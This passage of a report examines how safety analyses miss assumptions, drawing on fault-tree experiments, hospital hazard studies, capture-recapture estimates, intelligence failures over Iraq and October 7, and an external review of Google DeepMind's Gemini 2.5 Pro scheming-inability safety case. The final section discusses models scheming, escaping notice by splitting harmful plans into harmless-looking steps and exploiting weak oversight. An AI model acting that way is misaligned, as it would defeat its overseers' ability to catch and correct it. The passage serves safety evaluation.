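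The last column shows what "other" would have been if people had forgotten the missing branches completely and divided the 100 failures among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before. The students in the first row came very close to doing this.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh because, with the same branches missing, the mechanics made about 41 percent of the necessary increase and the students only 16 percent. The experiment included only 29 mechanics, so the difference may be partly luck. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, although they still did not adjust fully. Expertise seems to help people notice a gap, but not enough for them to judge its size.

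A second study by Slovic and colleagues found the same effect, and also that people who saw a tree with missing branches thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. This gives developers an incentive to publish short lists of assumptions, because a short list may make a system appear safer than a longer, more honest list would.

Experts are also poor at judging how wrong they might be. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. Asking a team how many assumptions it has missed is therefore unlikely to produce a reliable answer.

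### Explanations for the effect

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability: people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and they are less likely to think of a cause that isn't in the diagram. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested this explanation and two others, ambiguity and credibility.

The branches are ambiguous if people aren't sure where a cause belongs. A student who sees no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem, so "Other" would stay small even though the student had remembered spark plugs. Credibility matters if people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, which is often reasonable. To tell the explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story they told participants, and separately observed people coming up with causes of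 a fault.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If availability is the cause, reviewers should write their own list of assumptions before they read the developer's. If readers trust the list too much, the developer should explain how people searched for assumptions and what they didn't examine. If the categories are ambiguous, clearer definitions would help. Writing a separate list first is probably worthwhile whichever explanation is right, because reviewers can also use the two separate lists to estimate what is missing.

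*Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, in which the probability people give an event depends on its description and tends to be higher when the description divides the event into specific possibilities. This fits the car experiment, where people gave the same group of causes 46.8 percent when most of them were named and 14 percent when all of them were called "other". Evidence for the theory also shows that the parts add up to more than the whole by a wider margin for judgments of probability than for judgments of frequency. The car experiment asked about frequencies, so people judging the probability that a guarantee will fail for an unlisted reason might do even worse.

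### Two teams examining the same system

In 2009, two teams of hospital staff in the same English health service trust examined how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, in which a team maps the steps of a process and lists the ways each could go wrong. Each team found 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Together, the lists contained 83 different failures, so each team missed at least 33.

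Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with the trust's records of real incidents. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. This may be because both teams worked through the steps of prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs. It is easy to ask how each step might be done badly and forget that somebody might skip it.

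Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other health professionals to review the results. Only three replied, but one noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. In Dewar's experience, too, a newcomer to a list of assumptions will often add something obvious.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five people, matched by occupation, worked separately on the same day. One group spent two hours on the structured what-if technique, in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other spent six hours on a version of FMEA for healthcare.

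The what-if group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72. Only 17 of the what-if group's risks had a full match on the FMEA group's list, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further analysis. None of these had a full match on the what-if group's list, and seven had no match at all. Yet all five members of the what-if group thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

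This experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the methods, because the groups also had different members and different amounts of time. The antibiotic teams used the same method and still produced very different lists, so different members alone may explain the difference. The choice of method can also matter. *The evaluation of methods for the prospective patient safety hazard analysis* applied three methods to oxygen therapy on hospital wards and listed 186 hazards. Fault trees and FMEA covered the system better than a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in the chemical industry.

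Potts and colleagues also found important problems that both groups had largely missed. Earlier investigations of the service had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major source of risk, but it hardly appeared on either list. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but put the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. (One related risk, that a patient might not understand a new dose, did make its final list.)

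Both groups missed some of the same things partly because they worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only the steps the service controlled. Two teams checking a safety guarantee would face the same problem if both started from the developer's formal model, since neither would have much reason to look at anything outside it.

### Estimating how much both teams missed

When two teams' lists hardly overlap, both teams have probably missed a lot. Capture–recapture estimation uses the overlap to estimate how many items exist in total, including those neither team found. Biologists use it to count animals. They tag and release some, then later check what share of a second catch has tags. Software engineers also use it to estimate the number of faults in a document. Two inspectors read the document separately, and the faults both find are like the tagged animals in the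 second catch.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, use the method to estimate hazards. If the first team finds n₁ items, the second finds n₂, and m items are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 18 of a guarantee's assumptions, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 18 assumptions, or 56 percent. If it found the same share of all the assumptions, its 15 are 56 percent of the total, so the total is 18 × 15 / 10 = 27. Together, the teams found 18 + 15 − 10 = 23 different assumptions, which leaves about four that neither team found.

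This lets people estimate recall without having the full list. In the example, the teams' combined recall is 23/27, or 85 percent.

The formula works only if the teams search separately. It can't be applied to the roughly three dozen implicit assumptions that Army planners added to RAND's Force XXI list, because the planners had already read the list. In a premortem, only the sheets people fill in silently count as separate searches.

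When the numbers are small, a slight change in how many assumptions the teams share can also change the estimate a lot. If they had shared eight, the estimated total would have been about 34, with nine missing. If they had shared 12, it would have been 22.5, with one or two missing.

For the antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures, of which the two teams together missed about 64. Potts and colleagues estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks. They used a version of the formula that still works when two lists have nothing in common, and counted each partial match as half a match. The two groups had together found roughly 110 different risks, so about 80 were missing.

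These estimates also depend on how people judge which items match. When two researchers independently compared the lists from the warfarin service, they agreed only moderately at first. The estimate would have been about 260 if they had counted only full matches, and about 150 if they had counted partial matches as full ones. Matching assumptions may be even harder, since somebody has to decide whether "the brakes work" matches "the brake fluid is not contaminated".

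### How the estimate has performed

Caseley and colleagues tried the method on a real purchase by the UK Ministry of Defence. Two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a military vehicle, and each kept a hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment, and a second auditor compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

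| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| First contractor's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Second contractor's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated missing | 11.5 | 0.9 |

The halfway comparison was useful whether or not the estimate was accurate, because it showed what each contractor had missed. One had listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. Caseley and colleagues point out that these hazards look obvious, so missing them shows how hard even simple hazards can be to identify.

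They suggest that the lists became more similar because the contractors' searches had matured. This is plausible, but the second auditor may also have matched hazards more generously than the first. The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If there were 67 or 68 hazards halfway through, the contractors didn't find them all later, because their final logs contained only 46 different hazards. Some may have disappeared when the designs changed, and the halfway estimate may have been too high because the two designs differed, but the figures don't show which explanation is right.

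Caseley and colleagues had no accident records to compare with their final estimate of about one missing hazard, and they note that even a system's full accident history might not reveal all its hazards.

They say they are more confident in the results because the contractors worked from the same requirements, followed the same safety standard, used similar techniques and employed people of about the same ability. These similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that both contractors overlooked the same hazards, which is a reason to doubt that only one hazard was missing.

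The hospital studies allow a rough check of the formula because the researchers had other records of what could go wrong. In both cases, the formula correctly indicated that the teams had missed a lot, and the other records contained important problems that were on neither list. But those records weren't complete either, so they can't show whether 147 or 190 was close to the true total. The estimate for the antibiotics also didn't show that the missing failures included the one staff reported most often.

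### Why the estimate is likely to be too low for assumptions

The formula works only if the second team is no more likely to find the assumptions the first team found than the ones it missed. This is rarely true, because some assumptions are easier to find than others. In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20, all of which are among the 30. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 20 = 30, so the first team appears to have found everything. That may be right, or the second team may have searched quickly and found only the easy hazards.

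The error can be large even if the teams never communicate and have nothing else in common. Suppose a guarantee has 40 assumptions. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finding any of the 20 easy ones but only a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each team will find 16 easy assumptions and two hard ones, and about 13 assumptions will be on both lists. The formula then gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23 different assumptions, so they seem to have missed two, but they have missed 17, nearly all of them hard.

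Teams with the same training make the problem worse, because both are likely to miss the same assumptions. In the table below, the guarantee really has 27 assumptions. One team always finds 18 and the other 15, and only the number found by both changes.

| Found by both | Different assumptions found | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 21 | 1.5 | 6 |
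| 14 | 19 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 15 | 18 | 0 | 9 |

As the teams become more alike, they find fewer assumptions in total, but their combined list looks more complete. A developer who hired two similar teams of experts could get a less complete list than one who hired two very different teams, but be more confident in it.

Both teams may also lack the knowledge to recognize some assumptions. Suppose the guarantee in the first row has another 13 of these. The teams still find 18 and 15 assumptions, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 27. But the true total is now 40, so 17 assumptions are missing rather than four. The teams can't detect this error from their lists, because the formula uses only the assumptions they found.

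The toy proof about the car and the wall is an extreme case. Two teams of mathematicians might each read the proof and list the same three premises. The estimated total would be 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, which implies that nothing is missing, even though neither team mentioned braking. More teams of mathematicians would probably agree with them, which would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

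Engineers face a similar problem when they install backup systems. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because the designers hadn't separated the electrical cables that controlled them. Two review teams can also both fail for a shared reason, for example because they used the same textbook, diagram or briefing from the developer.

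The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on hardware and the other on software, their lists may share only two assumptions even though both teams are thorough. With lists of 18 and 15, the formula would then give an estimate of 135. This error is less dangerous for a guarantee, because it leads people to keep searching when they could have stopped.

When two teams examine the same thing, low overlap between their findings is therefore good evidence that their list is incomplete. High overlap is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, so a developer could reasonably use the formula to reject a list but not to approve one.

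Developers can also test the formula on their own reviewers by deleting 20 known assumptions from a list, asking two teams to look for them separately, and seeing how close the estimate comes to 20. If it came to 14, they would know these teams tend to miss the same things. But the estimate would probably be further off for assumptions that nobody has found.

Choosing teams with different knowledge will probably help more than refining the formula. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods and sources of information, including records of past failures. They also suggest that a team write down any issue that seems outside the scope of its analysis, and review these regularly to see whether the scope should change. At the warfarin service, this would have kept patients' understanding of their treatment under discussion after the FMEA group set it aside.

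## What reviews, surveys and case histories show

Experiments show how a technique performs when people are required to use it. At work, analysts may skip it, save it for questions that suit it, or go through the steps without much thought. To study how analysts use these techniques at work, researchers have read finished reports, surveyed analysts, collected practitioners' accounts and studied famous failures. This evidence is closer to everyday use than laboratory experiments are, but almost none of it includes a fair comparison group or known correct answers.

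### Sixty-three intelligence reports

For a 2016 RAND pilot study, Artner, Girven and Bruce looked for signs of structured techniques in 63 finished American intelligence reports. Some came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint judgments for all the intelligence agencies.

| Reports | Number read | Number showing a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), key assumptions check, debate between two teams, warning indicators |
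| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenario exercise and "what if" exercise; two others had only a box or appendix |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four topics | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

Altogether, 18 of the 63 reports (29 percent) showed use of a technique. The share in everyday intelligence writing was probably lower, because RAND chose the CIA's longest type of current report, expecting to find techniques there, and left out council memos shorter than five pages. The count may also have missed some uses, since analysts can check their assumptions early in a project and never mention it. RAND thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all included a note on how the analysts had designed the research.

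One CIA assessment centered on a key assumptions check. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment on a high-priority topic. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what they didn't know, worked out what would follow if it were false, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and judged how much the conclusion depended on it.

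RAND's reviewers thought the check had helped the analysts see what could change the situation and discuss a range of plausible outcomes. They doubted it would suit a senior official who wanted a single forecast. They praised how the analysts had handled the four assumptions but did not look for any the analysts had missed, so nobody can estimate recall from this example.

By contrast, one National Intelligence Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers considered open to challenge. They recommended weighing the evidence for and against it and briefly examining what would follow if it were wrong. They don't say whether the memo stated the assumption, but many of the council's documents list key assumptions near the beginning, so this one may have too. Either way, outside readers noticed the assumption without any special procedure.

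The CIA assessments that used no technique tended to predict that the present situation or trend would continue, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind that prediction. A standing question such as "What if the trend stops?" might catch this weakness, because it can be asked of almost any forecast. The equivalent question for a safety guarantee might be "What if people start using the system differently?"

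RAND concluded that reports using techniques generally considered more possible outcomes and were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments. The first result is partly circular, since a report built on alternative scenarios will contain alternatives. The reviewers also knew which reports had used a technique, and analysts had used techniques only on questions about the future, so the two groups of reports differed in subject as well as method. RAND did not name the countries or topics the reports covered, so outsiders cannot check the reviewers' opinions. It also did not examine whether the reports' judgments were accurate. RAND presented the pilot as a demonstration of how a larger review could work, which the agencies did not fund, and not as a finding about intelligence reports in general.

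### How often analysts use the techniques

A 2004 law requires American intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, according to *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency for that dissertation, and one in three reported never using the techniques.

Analysts with training were more likely to use the techniques (p = .001). The association was moderately strong (Cramér's V = 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Analysts who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, but this association was weaker (V = 0.23) and only just statistically significant (p = .049). Neither result shows causation. Training may persuade people to use a technique, or people who already like it may sign up for the training.

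Time pressure had no significant relation to use of the techniques (p = .74). This is surprising, because almost everyone RAND interviewed reported that many analysts consider them too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines. Both findings could be true if nearly all analysts are busy, since differences in how busy they are may then not predict much. Analysts may also say "I don't have time" when they mean that they don't expect the technique to help, in which case longer deadlines won't persuade them to use it.

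Newer surveys are small but have similar results. In one at an American fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence, Coulthart writes that most analysts think the techniques are useful "just not for them". In another, 11 analysts at the European Union's intelligence analysis center returned questionnaires, which showed that staff seldom used the techniques, although most had some training.

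Analysts in different places also may not mean the same thing when they say they use a technique. Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, found that American instructors tend to teach separate tools, while European instructors put more emphasis on an overall method. They argue that researchers who overlook these differences get a distorted picture of how well the techniques work.

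None of these surveys measured how carefully analysts used the techniques. RAND warns that a technique is unlikely to help if it becomes a box-checking exercise, and even newly trained analysts in the British experiment often skipped the assumption-checking step. A regulator who asked AI developers only whether they had run a key assumptions check would not learn how carefully they had done it, since they could truthfully answer yes after an hour of filling in a form.

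### Testimony about premortems

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a pre-mortem*, give some of the most enthusiastic testimony for premortems. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. Miller and Rosenblum write that in a couple dozen concept reviews, the team and the concepts' sponsors "never failed to learn something new" from a premortem.

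This is a modest claim about completeness, since it would hold even if each premortem found one new problem and missed nine. It also comes from someone who ran the reviews and likes the method. But if it is accurate, about two dozen concepts reached the team with at least one weakness that their sponsors had not recognized, which is a good reason to distrust any list that only its writers have examined.

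Miller and Rosenblum also warn that opponents inside the government can use the list of problems to attack the plan, that someone may leak the results, and that participants may weaken the plan in a futile effort to remove every risk. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record.

Secrecy may well make people more candid, but it also prevents anyone from counting what those premortems found or comparing it with what later went wrong. A company selling an AI system would have similar reasons to keep its premortem private. It could perhaps keep the discussion confidential and publish the resulting list, but some people would then hold back anything they didn't want published.

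In 2012, the Journal of Accountancy quoted Huston, of an angel-investor group, as saying that premortems added "an extra level of certainty" to decisions. In the experiments, premortems made people less certain, at least until they had proposed solutions, so Huston's team may have felt more certain because it had dealt with the problems it found. Some possible causes of failure came up repeatedly, such as the chief executive's death or a better technology from somebody else. A team can turn recurring causes into a useful checklist, though repetition may also mean that people have stopped thinking of new ones.

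Klein has criticized how financial firms use the premortem. Klein wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street* with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors and finance professors. Gandhi cites it as an unpublished manuscript from 2019. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with Klein, Sonkin and Johnson, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to run a premortem properly.

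If professional investors can misuse such a simple exercise, a statement that a team "did a premortem" is weak evidence unless it explains what the team did. The complaint also makes the method harder to evaluate from experience, because its supporters can blame a bad result on misuse. To rule that out, someone who didn't yet know how the project turned out would have to check that the team had followed the procedure.

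### Iraq's weapons

The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons is probably the best-documented case of a bad assumption in intelligence. That October, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical stockpile and no evidence that Iraq had tried after 1991 to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons.

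The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces the error to a premise that Iraq very likely still had hidden weapons and wanted more. The commission thought this was a reasonable starting point because Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for stocks it had declared. But the premise "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

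The agencies had reason to be suspicious because they had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to having one than almost anyone expected. The false premise of 2002 was partly a correction of that mistake, and it illustrates the overcorrection that Chang and colleagues warn about.

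This premise was stated but not properly challenged. The estimate was titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, so anyone doing a key assumptions check would have written the premise down within minutes. They would have had more difficulty identifying information that could undermine it. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to the opposite conclusion.

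Less direct evidence had little effect. Iraq had bought aluminum tubes with the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story for a nuclear program. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* quotes a Senate finding that analysts assumed sources who denied the programs were "either lying or not knowledgeable". Listing a premise will not expose it as false if nearly every observation fits it, although analysts who notice that nothing could change their minds have reason to worry.

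The commission also found assumptions that were missing from the estimate. One was that the amount of satellite photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites had stayed about the same. The United States had more than doubled it from 2001 through 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had increased. They relied on this assumption when they saw more activity in the photographs and inferred that Iraq was doing more. Much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures.

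The analysts could not easily have thought of this in a key assumptions check, because none of them knew the relevant fact. The people who scheduled the satellites knew it, and one of them might have spotted the problem immediately if invited to the meeting. The case is therefore better evidence for choosing participants carefully than for any particular procedure.

Another missing assumption was that Saddam Hussein would not destroy the weapons while continuing to obstruct inspectors. Investigators later concluded that he had done roughly that, to get relief from sanctions and still look strong. The weapons analysts never considered how Iraqi politics might lead to such a choice. The commission called this a serious shortcoming, but doubted that considering politics would have changed the judgment, because the regional experts' assumptions also ruled out that possibility.

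Analysts left other premises unstated in the estimate. Their figure of up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons depended largely on Iraq's production capacity and on gaps in its accounts of past stocks. They had also leaned toward the worst case because American troops might soon face the weapons. The commission said that estimates should state such premises, both to help readers and to force analysts to be clear about them. A key assumptions check is well suited to this because the analysts already have the information.

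The case also shows how assumptions can go unnoticed when one conclusion is used to support another. Some chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq had only a small program. Then an informant code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons factories, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones. Their judgment about chemical weapons therefore depended on the honesty of an informant who had reported on biological weapons. An engineer who uses one verified component inside another can lose track of the first component's assumptions in the same way, unless a list of them comes with it.

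A similar problem arose when the CIA and the Department of Energy both concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were not for nuclear use, but considered other evidence sufficient. Their shared conclusion therefore had no single list of assumptions behind it, and the phrase "most agencies believe" concealed that each rejected a key part of the other's argument.

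Procedures for challenging assumptions, including MacEachin's linchpin analysis, already existed when US intelligence agencies made their prewar assessments of Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes an 11-week classroom program for new CIA analysts, whose courses taught them to question key assumptions. Yet the committee concluded that the presumption about Iraq was so strong that the agencies did not use their formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions and groupthink. The committee also concluded that managers did not encourage analysts to challenge their assumptions (reprinted by OnTheIssues).

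The Iraq case is therefore much better evidence that agencies can neglect a technique than that the technique would have worked. The commission encouraged creating groups "licensed to be troublesome", but called such mechanisms "at best, an incomplete solution" because analysts also had to test alternative explanations against each piece of evidence as they worked.

### Israel before October 7

On October 7, 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. Israel's military released its first internal investigation in February 2025. According to *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025), a brief from the American research institute FDD, the military acknowledged that it had not been prepared for a large-scale surprise attack.

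Several of Israel's premises had failed. It believed that an 11-day war in May 2021 had deterred Hamas from major action. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that Israel also thought it could contain Hamas or gradually weaken it without a large military operation. When Israel fought a different group in Gaza in 2022 and 2023, Hamas did not actively take part, which seemed to confirm that it did not want war. The military now thinks Hamas deceived it for more than a decade.

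These beliefs about Hamas were stated but insufficiently challenged. In 2022, Israeli military intelligence obtained a Hamas attack plan that it called Jericho Wall. It dismissed the plan as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. To do so, somebody had to compare the plan with a view of what Hamas could and would do.

Jericho Wall also shows a limit of the premortem. Israel's enemy had already written a detailed account of how Israel's defenses could fail, and a premortem participant who thought of the same attack would still have had to convince people who considered it unrealistic. The plan also did not reach everyone who might have taken it seriously. Ynetnews reports that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard about it two weeks into the war, although he had previously run both military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza.

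A less obvious premise was that a war would begin with a gradual deterioration rather than a surprise attack. All Israel News quotes the investigation as calling this a "flawed systemic mindset", which suggests that people took it for granted more than they argued for it. Israeli leaders relied on their intelligence services and a high-tech border fence to give them time to prepare, but the fence was designed to cope with periodic riots. Asking what kind of attack the fence had to stop, as part of a key assumptions check, might have exposed this. The same question applies to a safety guarantee when people start relying on a system for something its designers had not planned for.

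Israel's military intelligence service created a devil's advocate unit to challenge its estimates after the surprise attack of 1973. Even so, the Center for Israel Education (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review of estimates among the findings about October 7. It adds that the official inquiry into the 1973 war also found that Israel had underestimated its enemy, missed warning signs and been unprepared. The permanent unit evidently did not ensure that decision-makers took its objections seriously.

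Knowing about a possible mistake may not be enough to avoid it under pressure. Yaron Finkelman, who commanded the forces facing Gaza, had warned about Hamas's deception tactics. According to a journalist's account summarized by Ynetnews, he fell for the same tactics during a phone assessment at 3 a.m. on October 7.

How much these assumptions explain is still disputed. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy notes that experts have offered many interpretations of the failure, and the belief that Hamas was deterred is only one of them. If Israel had kept more troops near the border, for example, the same false beliefs might have done much less harm.

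### What a case history can prove

Cases like these can show that a premise could have been found. The aluminum tubes and the Jericho Wall plan are especially good evidence because both were available beforehand, so nobody has to rely on an official's later memory of having had doubts.

The cases can't show that a key assumptions check or premortem would have found the premise, or that finding it would have changed the decision. The inquiries had far more time and information than a team using either technique. The WMD Commission, which discovered the problem with the satellite photographs, read thousands of pages and interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials. A team meeting for an hour or two might have missed the problem.

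Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) warns that hindsight leads even experts to exaggerate what they would have known in advance. Senate staff sensibly tried to limit this by setting aside postwar discoveries until they had finished analyzing the prewar intelligence, but they still knew that the search for weapons was failing. The CIA's example of the Washington sniper also benefits from hindsight.

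Another problem is that governments investigate failures much more often than successes. Suppose analysts write 100 forecasts that all assume the current trend will continue, and 90 are correct. If officials investigate the ten failures, they will find the same bad assumption every time and may conclude that analysts should have rejected it. But the 90 correct forecasts relied on it too, so a technique that flagged it every time would have given ten useful warnings and 90 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a safety guarantee, but an investigator who looks only at failures will not see them.

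Successful uses of a technique are also hard to see. If a premortem leads a team to fix a weakness, the failure never happens, so nobody investigates it. Studying only disasters can therefore make a useful technique look worse than it is, and relying on its users' favorite stories can make it look better.

The people who relied on the main premises about Iraq and Hamas were already aware of them, so those two cases mostly show a failure to challenge assumptions. The satellite photographs case is closer to the problem of checking a safety guarantee for completeness, because the analysts' reasoning depended on a fact that none of them knew to ask about.

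RAND suggested a more informative way to choose cases. Reviewers could take a factual question that analysts could not answer at the time, such as the properties of a secret foreign weapon, and wait for reliable evidence of the answer. They could then check whether structured techniques had helped anyone get it right, particularly when most people believed something else. If they chose the questions before learning the answers and read every report on each one, they would see the assumptions that held as well as those that failed.

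## What reviews of AI safety arguments have found

Some developers of advanced AI systems now publish arguments that their systems are safe, and outsiders have begun to look for gaps in those arguments. The usual format is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that many other industries have since adopted them.

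Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. A team can turn defeaters into assumptions the same way it does with the causes of failure from a premortem. For example, "tired staff will approve the AI's code without reading it" becomes "staff read the AI's code carefully", and the team can then check whether its list includes that assumption.

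Most analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative, so reviewers may also find logical errors that a proof checker would have caught in a formal proof.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two main premises:

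1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on tests of each.

Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, T that it is stealthy enough, and A that it is aware enough. The premises H ⇒ (T ∧ A) and ¬T ∨ ¬A logically imply ¬H, so any missing assumption must be in the support for the premises or in what the terms mean.

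Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and challenging safety cases, and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, taking one branch each and criticizing each other's work. The team also drew a diagram of the system, brainstormed ways it could cause severe harm, read the sources Google DeepMind had cited, and looked for historical counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

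The review combined a step-by-step reading of the argument, similar to a key assumptions check, with reasoning from an imagined harm, similar to a premortem. However, no second team reviewed the same safety case with a different method, so nobody can tell how much the choice of method mattered.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what Google DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether "the AI model" included the tools, memory and other software around it. Two readers could therefore accept the claim while disagreeing about what all three terms meant.

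The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. This may be harsh on a research paper, but anyone relying on the safety case as a guarantee would need the missing details.

### Which defeaters were unstated assumptions

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. Google DeepMind had therefore noted at most half of all the defeaters, and less than half if the reviewers missed any. The overlap formula can't estimate how many both teams missed, because the reviewers had read Google DeepMind's list first.

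Some of the other ten defeaters came from unstated assumptions, and some showed that a written premise had little support. The table sorts the defeaters by the assumption each one challenges.

| Reviewers' objection | Assumption it challenges | Was it in the safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, memory, tools or excessive access could give the model what it lacks (five defeaters) | Tests of the model alone show what the whole system can do | No |
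| The main claim covers every kind of harm from misalignment, but the argument covers only scheming | Oversight would stop severe harm from anything except scheming | No |
| Employees might relax oversight or knowingly go along with the model | Employees who could stop harmful behavior would do so | No |
| Experts have not agreed on how much situational awareness is needed | The chosen level is the right minimum | Yes, with weak support |
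| Google DeepMind gave no evidence from operations that its oversight works | Human oversight is effective | Yes, with weak support |
| Google DeepMind set the pass mark for one group of tests arbitrarily | Models below the pass mark lack the ability | Yes, with weak support |

Seven of the ten defeaters come from unstated assumptions. Five of those seven challenge the same assumption, so there are only three unstated assumptions in total. Another reviewer could reasonably split the shared assumption into five, with one for prompts, one for memory and so on. This makes it hard to compare counts of missing assumptions across reviews.

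The assumption about the whole system is the most important of the three. Google DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. A model that can't work out where it is running might still learn this if an employee pastes the company's network documentation into its prompt. A model that isn't stealthy might still escape notice if the surrounding software lets it carry out a harmful plan as a series of harmless-looking steps.

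The assumption about oversight would have been hard to identify from the text alone. Before starting, the reviewers asked Google DeepMind what its main claim meant. They learned that the broad wording was intentional, because the company assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. RAND also used interviews to find out what planners had assumed.

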